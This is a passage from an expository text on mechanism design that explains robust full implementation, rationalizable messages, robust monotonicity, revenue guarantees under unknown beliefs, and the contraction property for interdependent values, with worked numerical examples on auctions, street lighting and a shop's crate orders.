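The theorem also does not apply to lotteries, since it covers only deterministic functions. *Posterior implementation*, a weaker requirement than ex post equilibrium, requires each agent's strategy to be optimal given what the mechanism reveals, instead of given everyone's full information. Jehiel, Meyer-Ter-Vehn and colleagues (2007), in *Posterior Implementation versus Ex-Post Implementation*, show by example that it can succeed where ex post implementation is generically impossible.

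Pham and Yamashita (2023), in *Auction Design with Heterogeneous Priors*, report that Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and Moldovanu later obtained the same kind of impossibility even for a designer who knows each agent's belief up to a small error.

### What a seller can be sure of earning

A seller usually wants to raise revenue rather than implement a particular function. So the theorem does not imply that the seller should use a dominant-strategy auction, since an auction whose outcome varies with the bidders' beliefs might earn more. In *Foundations of Dominant Strategy Mechanisms*, Chung and Ely (2007) asked when a seller who knows the distribution of values but not the bidders' beliefs should still use a dominant-strategy auction.

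An example from Pham and Yamashita, with the values rescaled, shows what is at stake. Two traders each value a stall at 30 or 60, with these probabilities:

| | Second trader's value is 30 | Second trader's value is 60 |
|---|---|---|
| First trader's value is 30 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| First trader's value is 60 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

If the traders believe this table too, the seller can run a second-price auction with side bets. Each trader who takes part receives 10 if the rival reports 30 and pays 20 if the rival reports 60. On average, a trader with a value of 30 breaks even on the bet and earns nothing in the auction, while a trader with a value of 60 loses 10 on the bet and earns 10 in the auction. The seller therefore takes the entire surplus, which averages 50.

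The best dominant-strategy auction earns 45. If the two traders report the same value, they toss a coin and the winner pays that value. If the reports differ, the trader who reports 60 wins and pays 45. Reporting honestly is a best reply to either report from the other trader, so this auction has an equilibrium that earns 45 whatever the traders believe.

Can any auction guarantee more? Suppose that traders with a value of 60 believe the table, but those with a value of 30 think the rival equally likely to have either value. By the revelation principle, it is enough to look at truthful direct mechanisms. Let q(v, w) be a trader's chance of winning, and p(v, w) the trader's payment, when their value is v and the rival's is w. A trader with a value of 30 will take part only if

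½p(30,30) + ½p(30,60) ≤ 15q(30,30) + 15q(30,60).

A trader with a value of 60 will report honestly only if (after halving both sides)

⅙p(60,30) + ⅓p(60,60) ≤ 10[q(60,30) − q(30,30)] + 20[q(60,60) − q(30,60)] + ⅙p(30,30) + ⅓p(30,60).

Adding the two and rearranging, the seller's average revenue from this trader is at most

10q(60,30) + 20q(60,60) + 5q(30,30) − 5q(30,60).

Only one trader can win at each profile, so the total from both traders is at most 10 + 10 + 20 + 5 = 45. With these beliefs, no auction has an equilibrium that earns more than the dominant-strategy auction. A seller who judges auctions by how they do under the worst beliefs can therefore do no better than 45.

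Chung and Ely prove this for private-value auctions in general, under a regularity condition on the distribution of values. Yamashita and Zhu (2017), in *On the Foundations of Ex Post Incentive Compatible Mechanisms*, extend it to ex post mechanisms with interdependent values, provided the interdependence is "only cardinal", meaning that others' information changes how much a type values the good but not how the types rank. The common principle, given in *Knowledge-Based Mechanisms*, is that ignoring unknown beliefs is optimal for a cautious designer if, for each value, a single worst-case belief can stand in for all the incentives that different beliefs create. In the example, that belief is the even odds held by traders with a value of 30. The paper also applies the principle to votes between two alternatives, where dominant-strategy rules are optimal under a regularity condition.

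The worst-case beliefs look odd, since traders with a value of 30 disagree with the seller about how values are related. Chung and Ely gave an example in which the result fails if all beliefs must come from a common prior, but Pham and Yamashita show that a very small departure from a common prior restores it. Suppose each trader's prior puts probabilities of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3 on the pairs of values (29.99, 29.99), (30, 59.99), (59.99, 30) and (60, 60). These values differ from those in the seller's table by at most a cent. Yet a trader whose value is exactly 30 is now certain that the rival's value is 59.99, and one whose value is 60 is certain that the rival's is also 60. In the auction with side bets, at most one trader then takes part, and a lone trader gets the stall for free, so revenue falls from 50 to zero.

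They prove that the best revenue guarantee equals the best dominant-strategy revenue however close the priors are, as long as they may differ at all. This makes Chung and Ely's argument more relevant to sellers with good data on past auctions. But the result depends on measuring closeness before the traders learn their values. Assumptions directly about what traders believe afterwards, such as those of Mariann Ollár and Antonio Penta, can give the designer much more freedom.

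Worst-case optimality is also a weak reason to recommend an auction, because another auction might do equally well in the worst case and better otherwise. *(No) foundations of dominant-strategy mechanisms* (2019) uses side bets to raise an objection of this kind. With three traders, for instance, the seller could run a dominant-strategy auction and, for a small fee, let two of them bet with each other on the third's report. The bet changes nobody's incentives in the auction. The seller earns the fee whenever the two disagree enough to bet, and loses nothing otherwise.

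The guarantee of 45 has another weakness. As Pham and Yamashita define it, a mechanism guarantees a revenue if, for all the beliefs considered, *some* equilibrium yields at least that much. In the auction above, a trader with a value of 60 gets the same payoff from reporting 30 as from reporting 60, whatever the rival reports. Both traders always reporting 30 is therefore also an equilibrium, in which the seller earns only 30. Novikov notes that the Russian theory of active systems calls the assumption that excludes such outcomes the "benevolence hypothesis": indifferent agents choose what suits the principal. That literature often replaces the hypothesis with arbitrarily small bonuses, which also work here. Lowering the prices from 30, 45 and 60 to 29, 44 and 59 makes honesty strictly better than lying, whatever the rival reports, and still earns the seller 44.

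### Worst information and worst equilibrium

Some guarantees are defined to hold whichever equilibrium the participants play. *Distributionally robust auction design* (2023) considers a seller who does not know the distribution of the bidders' independent private values but knows that the bidders avoid dominated strategies. With two bidders, a second-price auction with a random reserve price gives the best revenue guarantee across all equilibria in undominated strategies.

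Benjamin Brooks and Songzi Du go further in *Optimal Auction Design with Common Values* (2021), where the good has the same unknown value for every bidder. The seller knows the distribution of this value but not what the bidders know about it, and judges an auction by its lowest revenue across all the information the bidders might have and all the equilibria they might play.

Suppose, for example, that a seller offers a single buyer a stall for 40, and the stall is worth 0 or 100 with equal probability. A buyer who knows nothing more accepts, and the seller earns 40. But if the buyer gets a discouraging report whenever the stall is worth 0, and also in two thirds of the cases where it is worth 100, the buyer's estimate after such a report is exactly 40, so refusing is a best reply. The seller then sells only one time in six and earns 6.67 on average. No fixed price can guarantee the seller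 more than about 8.6 on average whatever the buyer's information.

A random price does much better. Suppose the seller draws the price p between 18.7 and 100, with density proportional to 1/p. A trader whose estimate is s accepts every price below s. The seller's expected revenue is then about 0.6·(s − 18.7) if s is above 18.7 and zero otherwise, so it is never below 0.6·(s − 18.7). Since the trader's estimate averages 50 whatever the information, the seller earns at least 18.7 on average. No mechanism can guarantee more. Under some information, the estimate is at least p with probability 18.7/p for every p in this range, so no price earns more than 18.7 on average.

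With several bidders, Brooks and Du's best auction is a *proportional auction*. Each bidder submits a single number. The sum of these bids determines the probability of a sale and the total payment, and the bidders share both in proportion to their bids. As the number of bidders grows, the revenue guarantee approaches the expected value of the good.

*On the Structure of Informationally Robust Optimal Mechanisms* (2024) extends the approach beyond auctions. The *guarantee* of a mechanism is its worst performance across all information structures and equilibria. The *potential* of an information structure is the best performance any mechanism can achieve under it in any equilibrium. No guarantee can exceed any potential, so if a mechanism's guarantee equals an information structure's potential, the mechanism has the highest possible guarantee and the information structure has the lowest possible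 potential. The random price and the worst-case estimates above are such a pair. Brooks and Du use linear programs to find others in problems of public expenditure, bilateral trade and auctions.

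## Equilibrium under every belief is rationalizability

Bergemann and Morris show that a designer can check whether every equilibrium is good on every type space with a single calculation on payoff types and messages. The calculation does not require specifying anyone's beliefs, so the designer does not have to find the equilibria of infinitely many type spaces.

### Deleting messages that no belief supports

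Start with all messages, so that Sᵢ⁰(θᵢ) = Mᵢ for every agent i and payoff type θᵢ. In round k + 1, keep message mᵢ for θᵢ if agent i could hold some belief λ about the pairs (θ₋ᵢ, m₋ᵢ) of the others' payoff types and messages such that

- λ gives positive probability only to pairs in which every mⱼ is still in Sⱼᵏ(θⱼ), and
- E_λ[uᵢ(g(mᵢ, m₋ᵢ), θ)] ≥ E_λ[uᵢ(g(mᵢ′, m₋ᵢ), θ)] for every message mᵢ′.

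The messages that survive every round are *rationalizable* for θᵢ. In a finite mechanism, a message drops out exactly when another message or a random mixture of messages does strictly better against every remaining pair, so the procedure repeatedly deletes strictly dominated messages.

In the earlier game between two agents with identical interests, the procedure deletes no messages, because truth is the best reply to truth and misreporting is the best reply to misreporting. Bergemann and Morris then add two outcomes and give the first agent a third message, which we can call "pass". The payoffs are now as follows, with the first agent's payoff listed first.

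| | Second agent tells the truth | Second agent misreports |
|---|---|---|
| First agent tells the truth | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| First agent misreports | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| First agent passes | 2, 2 | 2, 0 |

1. The first agent gets at most 1 from misreporting and always gets 2 from passing, so misreporting goes.
2. The second agent now gets 3 or 2 from the truth and nothing from misreporting, so the second agent's misreport goes too.
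3. The first agent gets 3 from the truth and 2 from passing, so "pass" goes, and only truth-telling is left.

With only the original four outcomes and no lotteries, no finite mechanism can do this. To eliminate the first agent's lie, the designer would need a message that gives that agent more than 1 when the partner lies, and only the right outcome, worth 3, does so. But then the partner could also get 3, the highest possible payoff, from the false report, so that report would survive every round of elimination. The same report would be rationalizable for two payoff types that require different outcomes.

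### From beliefs to a type space

The central result is that a message is rationalizable for θᵢ if and only if some type with payoff type θᵢ sends it in a Bayesian equilibrium on some type space. Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel proved this in 1987 for games in which everyone knows the payoffs. Pierpaolo Battigalli and Marciano Siniscalchi published a general version for games with private information in 2003, and Bergemann and Morris applied it to mechanisms.

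Suppose first that some type space has an equilibrium. For each payoff type, collect all the messages that types with this payoff type send. Each collected message is a best reply to its sender's belief, and that belief pairs each payoff type only with messages collected for it. So none of these messages can be eliminated first, and all of them survive.

For the converse, we choose a belief λ that justifies each surviving message mᵢ of each payoff type θᵢ. We then create a type called (θᵢ, mᵢ), which has payoff type θᵢ and believes that the others are the types (θⱼ, mⱼ) with the probabilities that λ gives to those pairs. If every type sends the message in its own name, every type is playing a best reply, so this is an equilibrium in which each surviving message is sent by some type.

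The construction gives each agent four types in the game with identical interests and no option to pass. I call the two payoff types A and B.

| Type | Payoff type | Report | Is certain that the other agent is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-honest | A | A | A-honest |
| A-lying | A | B | A-lying |
| B-honest | B | B | B-honest |
| B-lying | B | A | B-lying |

Suppose the first agent is A-honest and the second is A-lying. The designer receives the reports A and B and picks the wrong outcome, so both agents get 0. Neither thought this could happen. The agents know each other's strategies, as equilibrium requires, and are wrong only about each other's types, which equilibrium allows.

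A-honest and A-lying agents have the same payoff type and the same beliefs about payoff types. Both are certain that both agents have payoff type A, certain that the other is certain of it, and so on. They differ only in what they expect the other to do. The universal type space leaves out such redundant types, so Bergemann and Morris warn that a mechanism could succeed there and still fail on another type space. Redundant types also make it pointless to exclude mixed strategies, as proofs with modulo games do, because several types with the same payoff type, each sending a different message, look to everyone else like one agent choosing at random.

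Such failures can also occur with less stubborn beliefs. Bergemann and Morris also consider a mechanism that, like Palfrey's, lets the first agent reverse the second's report by accusing the second of lying. Every pure-strategy ex post equilibrium gives the right outcome, because either the second agent is always honest and the first never accuses, or the second always lies and the first always accuses. But suppose each agent follows one of these two conventions and believes the other follows the same one with probability 0.9. Each agent's expected payoff is then 2.7 from following their own convention and at most 0.9 from any other message. These strategies form an equilibrium and the beliefs come from a common prior, but the outcome is wrong one time in ten.

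### What "every equilibrium" now includes

For a finite mechanism, robust full implementation therefore means that every combination of rationalizable messages produces the outcome that f prescribes. Equilibrium normally rules out strategic uncertainty, but not when the designer allows for every belief, because any uncertainty about behaviour can then be represented as uncertainty about types. The designer can rely only on common knowledge that every agent is rational, meaning that each chooses a best reply to some belief.

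Robust partial implementation relies on much more. On the type space in the table, truth-telling by all four types of each agent is also an equilibrium, and this one equilibrium is enough for partial implementation. The designer allows for any uncertainty about payoff types but still assumes that each agent correctly expects the others to be honest.

Kunimoto and Saran (2020), in *Robust Implementation in Rationalizable Strategies in General Mechanisms*, point out that an infinite mechanism may have rationalizable messages on every type space but no equilibrium on some of them. Such a mechanism fails the equilibrium version of robust full implementation but can still satisfy a version defined only in terms of rationalizable messages. They give a social choice function that a designer can implement in the second sense but not in the first. The two versions coincide in finite mechanisms.

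### Robust monotonicity

The next task is to find which functions pass the test in some mechanism, and the answer has the same form as Maskin's and Jackson's. A deception β now specifies a set βᵢ(θᵢ) of reports that agents with payoff type θᵢ might make, always including the true one. It is harmful if some combination of these reports leads to a wrong outcome. The function f is *robustly monotonic* if, for every harmful β, there are an agent i, a payoff type θᵢ and a report θᵢ′ in βᵢ(θᵢ) for which the designer can always find a reward. That is, for every report θ₋ᵢ′ by the others, and every belief ψ about which true types might have sent it under β, there is an outcome y such that

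E_ψ[uᵢ(y, θ)] > E_ψ[uᵢ(f(θ′), θ)]

and, for every payoff type θᵢ″ of the same agent,

uᵢ(f(θᵢ″, θ₋ᵢ′), (θᵢ″, θ₋ᵢ′)) ≥ uᵢ(y, (θᵢ″, θ₋ᵢ′)).

As in Bayesian monotonicity, agent i gains by exposing the deception, but no payoff type of agent i would want the reward if the others' reports were true. In *Robust implementation in general mechanisms*, Bergemann and Morris (2011) prove that this condition is necessary for robust full implementation and, with mild extra assumptions, sufficient.

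The condition's necessity follows from the deletion procedure. Suppose a mechanism robustly implements f, but the designer cannot reward anyone for exposing β. Let each payoff type θᵢ send any message that is rationalizable for some θᵢ′ in βᵢ(θᵢ). Each of these messages is a best reply to some belief that the others choose from their own enlarged sets, since a better reply would give the designer a way to reward someone for exposing β. All these messages therefore survive deletion, and because the mechanism implements f, β cannot lead to a wrong outcome.

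Robust monotonicity is equivalent to Bayesian monotonicity holding on every type space. To show that robust monotonicity implies Bayesian monotonicity, take any type space and any deception on it, and let βᵢ(θᵢ) be the set of payoff types that agent i may report when its payoff type is θᵢ. By robust monotonicity, there is an agent i who should object. For each report by the others, this agent's actual belief about who sent it is one possible ψ, so there is a suitable y. Together, these outcomes form the objection that Bayesian monotonicity requires. The second inequality holds at every profile, so it also holds on average.

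For the other direction, suppose no reward works against β. Then for each θᵢ and each report θᵢ′ in βᵢ(θᵢ), some report by the others and some belief ψ rule out every candidate reward. Bergemann and Morris build a type space with one type for each pair (θᵢ, θᵢ′) and give that type the corresponding belief ψ. They add types who are certain of the others' payoff types, so these types' incentives must hold at each profile of payoff types. Bayesian monotonicity fails on this type space.

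### How much stronger than Maskin's condition

Robust monotonicity implies Maskin monotonicity. If ψ puts probability one on a single true profile θ, the first inequality means that agent i prefers y to f(θ′) at θ, and the second, applied to θᵢ′ alone, means that i does not prefer y to f(θ′) at θ′. These are Maskin's two inequalities, but robust monotonicity requires the second for every payoff type agent i might have, while Maskin requires it only for the type everyone knows i has.

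The simplest deceptions already show how much this adds. Let only one payoff type θᵢ of one agent be tempted to claim θᵢ′, while everyone else is honest. Combining the two inequalities, we find

uᵢ(f(θ), θ) > uᵢ(f(θᵢ′, θ₋ᵢ), θ) for every θ₋ᵢ.

So if a lie changes the outcome at even one profile, telling the truth must be strictly better at every profile. The majority vote between a and b fails this test. A voter who prefers a can change the result by voting b if the other two are split, so honesty would also have to be strictly better when the other two both vote b, but then the third vote makes no difference. So no fine like the one that fixed the earlier vote can work for every belief the voters might hold, even though majority rule is Maskin monotonic, since the winner can change from a to b only if some voter has switched to b. The street-lighting transfers pass the test, but they still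 have to withstand deceptions in which several traders lie at once.

Even strict incentives for honesty and full agreement among the agents may not guarantee a good outcome. Bergemann and Morris describe three agents with identical interests, each of type 1 or type 2. The right outcome is a if all three are type 1, b if two are, c if one is, and d if none is. Outcome a is worth 1 to everyone when it is right and 0 when it is wrong. Each of the other outcomes is worth a small amount, say 0.1, when it is right and −1 when it is wrong.

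Suppose everyone always claims to be type 1, so that the designer always picks a. If the agents knew one another's types, any of them could object by naming the right outcome, and Maskin monotonicity holds. But if each agent thinks the others' types are independent and equally likely to be 1 or 2, the best objection for an agent of type 2 is to ask for c. That is right half the time and yields ½·0.1 − ½·1 = −0.45 on average, while a yields 0. An agent of type 1 has even less to gain by objecting. All of them would like to escape the lie, but the reports are the same whatever the true types are, and nobody knows which outcome to ask for instead.

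Designers can relax the requirement by letting agents move in stages. Müller (2018), in *Robust Implementation in Weakly Perfect Bayesian Strategies*, studies such dynamic mechanisms without restricting agents' initial beliefs or how they revise them. Full implementation across all type spaces then requires ex post incentive compatibility and a dynamic version of robust monotonicity that is weaker than the original. Together with a condition excluding total indifference, these requirements are also sufficient.

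### Rationalizable messages when everyone knows the state

Strategic uncertainty can defeat a mechanism even when the agents have nothing to learn about one another's preferences. Bergemann, Morris and Tercieux (2011), in *Rationalizable implementation*, return to Maskin's setting, in which every agent knows the whole profile θ (the *state*), and require every combination of rationalizable messages to give f(θ). This takes *strict* Maskin monotonicity: whenever f(θ) differs from f(θ′), there must be an agent i and an outcome y with

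uᵢ(f(θ), θ) > uᵢ(y, θ) and uᵢ(y, θ′) > uᵢ(f(θ), θ′).

Maskin's original condition allows the first inequality to be an equality. An honest agent would then be indifferent between objecting and keeping quiet. This need not be a problem under Nash equilibrium, because the others may want to change their messages in response to a needless objection, in which case the messages are not an equilibrium. Under rationalizability, an objection is rationalizable if it is a best reply to something the others might rationally send, and a needless objection would produce the wrong outcome.

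Bergemann and colleagues prove that strict Maskin monotonicity is also sufficient if f is *responsive* (it picks different outcomes in different states) and satisfies *no worst alternative* (it never gives an agent their worst outcome). According to Xiong's *Rationalizable Implementation of Social Choice Functions*, such different ideas about behaviour lead to nearly the same condition because of the no-worst-alternative assumption.

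Suppose f gives agent 4 the worst possible outcome in some state. When the others send rationalizable messages, even agent 4's best reply yields this outcome, so all its messages are equally good for it. Every message is then a best reply and rationalizable. The mechanism must therefore produce the outcome f prescribes in that state regardless of what agent 4 sends.

But the designer does not know the state. One of Xiong's examples has four agents and three states. In each state, the right outcome is the worst one for one agent and the favourite of everyone else. That one agent is agent 4 in the first state, agent 3 in the second and agent 2 in the third. Xiong's mechanism uses the agents' reports to decide whom to ignore. For instance, if agents 1, 2 and 3 all report the first state, the designer picks the right outcome for that state, whatever agent 4 reports.

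Xiong's general condition, *strict event monotonicity*, drops both assumptions and is necessary and sufficient when there are three or more agents. It has its own chain of deletions. If f never gives any agent their worst outcome, the order of these deletions does not matter, and the condition reduces to a form of strict Maskin monotonicity.

For social choice functions, a designer who insists on rationalizable messages can implement less than one who trusts Nash equilibrium. Kunimoto and Saran note that this reverses when the designer would accept several outcomes and wants each of them to be possible. Each acceptable outcome then has to come from some combination of rationalizable messages, which need not be an equilibrium. Takashi Kunimoto and Roberto Serrano showed this in 2019.

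Ritesh Jain, Ville Korpela and Michele Lombardi extended the characterizations to the two-player case in 2025. Jain, Lombardi and Penta (2024) extended them to agents with private information in *Strategically robust implementation*, which gives a tight characterization they call iterative interim monotonicity. Kunimoto and Saran's sufficiency proof uses an infinite mechanism in which agents name whole numbers, the kind of device Jackson criticized. In late 2026, Novikov still listed implementation by finite, direct mechanisms under incomplete information among the field's main unsolved problems.

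## How much interdependence full implementation can bear

In the street-lighting example, γ is the weight of every other trader's type in each trader's value. At every γ, the payments make reporting truthfully a best reply when the others do. Robust full implementation also requires truth to be the only rationalizable report. Bergemann and Morris show in *Robust Implementation in Direct Mechanisms* that, with I traders, the direct mechanism robustly fully implements the efficient rule if γ is below 1/(I − 1), and that no mechanism can if γ is at or above that limit.

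### How lies shrink

Let S be the sum of the other traders' true types and S′ the sum of their reports. If trader i is sure of both, a report of r gives trader i a payoff of κ times

(θᵢ + γS)(r + S′) − γrS′ − ½r².

The first product is the value of the lighting, and the remaining terms are the payment. Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives

r = θᵢ + γ(S − S′).

The best report is the trader's own type plus γ times the total amount by which the others understate theirs. This makes the planner's estimate of what a unit is worth to the trader, r + γS′, equal to the true value, θᵢ + γS. A trader who is unsure about the others uses the expected total understatement. If the result lies outside the range from 0 to 1, the best report is the nearest endpoint.

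The deletion procedure starts by allowing each of the other I − 1 traders to misreport by as much as 1. Their misreports add up to at most I − 1, so no best reply is further than γ(I − 1) from the truth. Once everyone knows this, best replies must lie within (γ(I − 1))² of the truth. After k rounds, every remaining report is within (γ(I − 1))ᵏ of the truth. If γ is below 1/(I − 1), this distance shrinks to zero as k grows.

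With three traders and γ = ¼, it halves in every round.

| Rounds of deletion | Largest possible misreport | Reports left for a trader of type 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.35 to 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.475 to 0.725 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.569 to 0.631 |
| 7 | 0.008 | 0.592 to 0.608 |

After seven rounds, the planner can be wrong about the efficient quantity by at most 0.035 units.

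In theory, full implementation succeeds at any γ below the limit, but some values require traders to reason through many more rounds than others. At γ = 0.45, the largest possible misreport shrinks by only a tenth in each round, so it takes 44 rounds to bring every report within 0.01 of the truth. If traders reason only three rounds ahead, they may still misreport by up to 0.73.

### Everyone reports one half

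Now let γ be ¾, still with three traders. The limit is ½, and γ(I − 1) is 1.5, so the procedure never deletes anything. Bergemann and Morris describe beliefs under which this leads to a particularly bad equilibrium. Suppose each trader of type θᵢ is certain that both of the others have type

½ + (½ − θᵢ)/1.5.

Traders with low types therefore think the others' types are high, and vice versa.

| Trader's own type | Type they expect both others to have | Value they expect per unit | Best report if the others report ½ |
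|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 1.25 | ½ |
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 1.25 | ½ |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.25 | ½ |
| 0.8 | 0.30 | 1.25 | ½ |
| 1 | 0.17 | 1.25 | ½ |

Everyone reporting ½, whatever their type, is an equilibrium. A trader of type 0.2, for instance, thinks the others are understating their types by 0.4 in total and so adds ¾ of 0.4 to their own type. The planner then provides 3.75 units at every type profile, while the efficient quantity ranges from 0 to 7.5. If all three types are 0, the planner spends 7.03 on lighting that is worth nothing to anyone. Under the same beliefs, truth-telling is also an equilibrium, and it gives the efficient quantity at every profile.

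In this equilibrium, a trader of type 0 thinks the others have type 0.83, and traders of type 0.83 are certain that everyone else has type 0.28. The trader of type 0 is therefore certain that the others are wrong about the trader's own type. No common prior could produce such beliefs, so a designer who could count on a common prior would not face this equilibrium.

These beliefs are possible only because γ is large. At γ = ¼, a trader of type 0 would have to think the others each had type 1.5 to expect the same value as everyone else, but no type is above 1. Traders of all types can expect the same value if and only if γ is at least 1/(I − 1).

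A different mechanism would not help. Morris (2017), in *Informationally Robust Implementation*, notes that with these beliefs there is "always a pooling equilibrium", in which all types of a trader behave alike. In a finite mechanism, the game in which each trader is known to value a unit at 1.25 has a Nash equilibrium, possibly in mixed strategies. If every type of each trader plays that trader's strategy from this equilibrium, nobody's behaviour depends on their type. Every type then expects the same value, so a best reply for one type is a best reply for all. These strategies are therefore also an equilibrium of the original game, and the outcome does not depend on the types.

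The extra messages in Whitmeyer's example and Glover's contract worked by attracting only some types. Here, all types of a trader rank every pair of options the same way, so no message can attract only some of them. Bergemann and Morris infer that much of the power of the earlier literature's elaborate mechanisms comes from assumptions about what the designer knows about beliefs.

### The contraction property

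Bergemann and Morris's general result covers environments that share two features with the lighting example. The first is an *aggregator*, a single number hᵢ(θ) through which types affect agent i's preferences, so that

uᵢ(y, θ) = vᵢ(y, hᵢ(θ)).

The aggregator, which in the example is the value of a unit of lighting, is continuous and strictly increasing in the agent's own type. The second feature is *strict single crossing*, which means that an agent's preference between two outcomes can switch at most once as the aggregator rises. A trader who prefers three units at a high price to two units at a low price will still prefer the three units if lighting becomes more valuable to them.

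As before, βᵢ(θᵢ) is the set of reports that payoff type θᵢ might make, including the true one. The aggregators satisfy the *contraction property* if, for every β that allows some lie, there are an agent i, a type θᵢ and a false report θᵢ′ in βᵢ(θᵢ) such that the two differences

θᵢ − θᵢ′ and hᵢ(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ) − hᵢ(θᵢ′, θ₋ᵢ′)

have the same sign for all types θ₋ᵢ of the others and all reports θ₋ᵢ′ that β allows those types to make. In other words, somebody has a lie so large that the others' lies can never cancel it out. If this agent understates their type, the planner is certain to underestimate their aggregator too.

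To check the property in the lighting example, let c be the size of the largest misreport that β allows, and pick a trader who might make it. The other traders' misreports can offset it by at most γ(I − 1)c, which is less than c when γ is below 1/(I − 1).

A social choice function f is *strictly ex post incentive compatible* if, at every type profile, lying makes an agent strictly worse off when the others are honest. Bergemann and Morris's first theorem is that the direct mechanism robustly fully implements f if f satisfies this condition and the aggregators satisfy the contraction property.

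The proof supposes that some lies survive every round of deletion. By the contraction property, some type θᵢ has a surviving report θᵢ′, say one that is too low, which always makes the planner underestimate hᵢ. Compare it with a slightly higher report, θᵢ′ + ε:

- If the agent's aggregator really were what θᵢ′ implies, the agent would prefer the outcome from θᵢ′, by strict incentive compatibility.
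- If it were what θᵢ′ + ε implies, the agent would prefer the outcome from θᵢ′ + ε.
- The preference must therefore switch somewhere between these two values, and by single crossing it does not switch back.
- The agent's true aggregator is higher than both if ε is small enough, so the agent prefers the outcome from θᵢ′ + ε.

This holds for any types the others have and any surviving reports they make, so θᵢ′ should have been deleted. In this argument, a slightly smaller lie beats the original lie, but the truth may not, so the procedure can take many rounds.

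### Why the condition is necessary in every mechanism

The second theorem concerns *responsive* functions, for which any change in an agent's type changes the outcome for at least one profile of the other agents' types. If some mechanism with compact message sets robustly fully implements a responsive function f, then f is strictly ex post incentive compatible and the aggregators satisfy the contraction property. Compactness, which integer games lack, ensures that some messages survive deletion.

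The need for strictness is easier to show. Suppose that at some profile, type θᵢ likes the outcome meant for θᵢ′ at least as much as its own. Then a message that is rationalizable for θᵢ′ is also a best reply for θᵢ, so θᵢ may send it. Since the mechanism must still produce the right outcome, f must assign the two types the same outcome whatever the others' types are, so f is not responsive.

The contraction property must hold for every β that allows lies. When f is responsive, two types of the same agent can never share a rationalizable message. There must therefore be a first round in which a message belonging to a type θᵢ′ is eliminated for some type θᵢ that β allows to claim to be θᵢ′. In that round, the others might still send the messages of any types that β allows them to claim. Since the eliminated message is no longer a best reply for θᵢ, for each such set of messages, belonging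 to types θ₋ᵢ′, there is an outcome y that θᵢ prefers to f(θ′), whichever types really sent them. But type θᵢ′ cannot prefer y to f(θ′) when the others' types really are θ₋ᵢ′, or the mechanism would not give f(θ′) at that profile. Under single crossing, these preferences imply the contraction property.

The proof also shows why extra messages do not help here. A new message can eliminate a lie only by offering an outcome that the liar wants and an honest agent does not. If such an outcome exists for every harmful pattern of lies, the contraction property holds, and then the outcome of a slightly more honest report in the direct mechanism is already a suitable reward. In these environments, the contraction property is equivalent to robust monotonicity, which is necessary for robust implementation even if the designer may use integer games.

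The outcome y may have to be a lottery, because sometimes only a random mixture of messages does better than the deleted one. Bergemann and Morris say they do not know whether the contraction property is necessary when the designer cannot use lotteries. They show only that the property is necessary for the direct mechanism to work when f is deterministic and varies continuously with the types.

The aggregator condition is less restrictive than it may look. It holds automatically in an auction where each bidder wants one unit, because types matter to a bidder only through the value of winning. The idea can also extend to cases with no aggregator. In Bergemann and Morris's version of the lighting problem with two goods and two-dimensional types, the direct mechanism works if the weights on an agent's own information add up to more than the weights on the other agent's.

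### Who depends on whom

The limit of 1/(I − 1) applies when every trader gives the same weight to every other trader's type. More generally, let trader i's value be

hᵢ(θ) = θᵢ + (sum over the others of γᵢⱼθⱼ),

and put the absolute values of the weights γᵢⱼ in a square table, or matrix, with zeros on the diagonal. Bergemann and Morris prove that the contraction property holds if and only if the largest eigenvalue of this matrix is below 1.

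Let cⱼ be the largest misreport that trader j might still make. In the next round, trader i can misreport by at most the sum of |γᵢⱼ|cⱼ over the other traders. Each round of deletion therefore multiplies the list of these maximum misreports by the matrix of absolute weights, and repeated multiplication shrinks any such list to zero exactly when the matrix's largest eigenvalue is below 1. When all the weights equal a positive γ, that eigenvalue is γ(I − 1). The test uses absolute values because misreports can go in either direction, so a negative weight allows as much misreporting as a positive weight of the same size.

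With two traders, the largest eigenvalue is the square root of |γ₁₂γ₂₁|, so one of the weights can be well above 1. This can happen when one trader knows less than the other. Suppose the benefit of lighting to each trader is the sum of a common part and a private part, and each trader sees one noisy signal of their own benefit. Suppose also that these parts and the noise terms are independent and normally distributed, all with a variance of 1 except the first trader's noise, which has a variance of 9. Bergemann and Morris's formula then gives γ₁₂ = 1.8 and γ₂₁ = 1/21. The first trader should give the neighbour's signal more weight than their own, but the largest eigenvalue is only about 0.29 because the second trader has little reason to react to the first trader's lies.

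Interdependence is a problem only when influence feeds back among traders. If influence runs in only one direction, the weights can be any size. Suppose the first trader's value is private, the second's also depends on the first's type, and the third's depends on both. The largest eigenvalue is then zero. The first round of deletion leaves the first trader with only truthful reporting, the second round does the same for the second trader, and the third round does the same for the third.

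Deriving the weights from a statistical model is in some tension with robustness, because the model requires everyone to know how the signals arise, while robustness means assuming that the designer knows nothing about beliefs. Bergemann and Morris respond that the agents might have further information about one another's signals, unknown to the designer, provided it would not change anyone's estimate of their own value once all the signals were known. They call this "an admittedly stark story".

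### Agents who all want the same thing

When γ = 1, all agents have the same value at every type profile. If they also share the designer's aim, efficient rules are ex post incentive compatible. But γ(I − 1) is at least 1 with two or more agents, so the contraction property fails and robust full implementation of a responsive rule is impossible.

Suppose two partners own a shop and want to order exactly as many crates as their customers will buy. Each knows how many crates their own customers want, between 0 and 10, and the shop orders the sum of their reports. If both numbers are 5 and each partner correctly believes the other's is 5, both want to order 10. A partner who expects the other to report 3 will then report 7, and a partner who expects the other to report 7 will report 3. If each expects the other to report 3, both report 7, and the shop orders 14 crates because each partner was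 wrong about what the other would report.

No other mechanism would solve this problem for every belief. If each partner is certain that the other's number is 10 minus their own, both are sure that the total is 10 whatever their own number is, so a pooling equilibrium exists in any finite mechanism.

### Strict incentives in an auction

The same limit first appeared in work on auctions. *Efficient and Dominance Solvable Auctions with Interdependent Valuations* (Chung and Ely 2019, first circulated in 2000) studies a single good whose value to bidder i is aθᵢ plus the sum of the other bidders' types. Dividing by a gives the form used here, with γ = 1/a. In the generalized second-price auction, bidders report their types, and the highest report wins. The winner pays what the good would be worth to them if their type were equal to the second-highest report and all the other reports were true.

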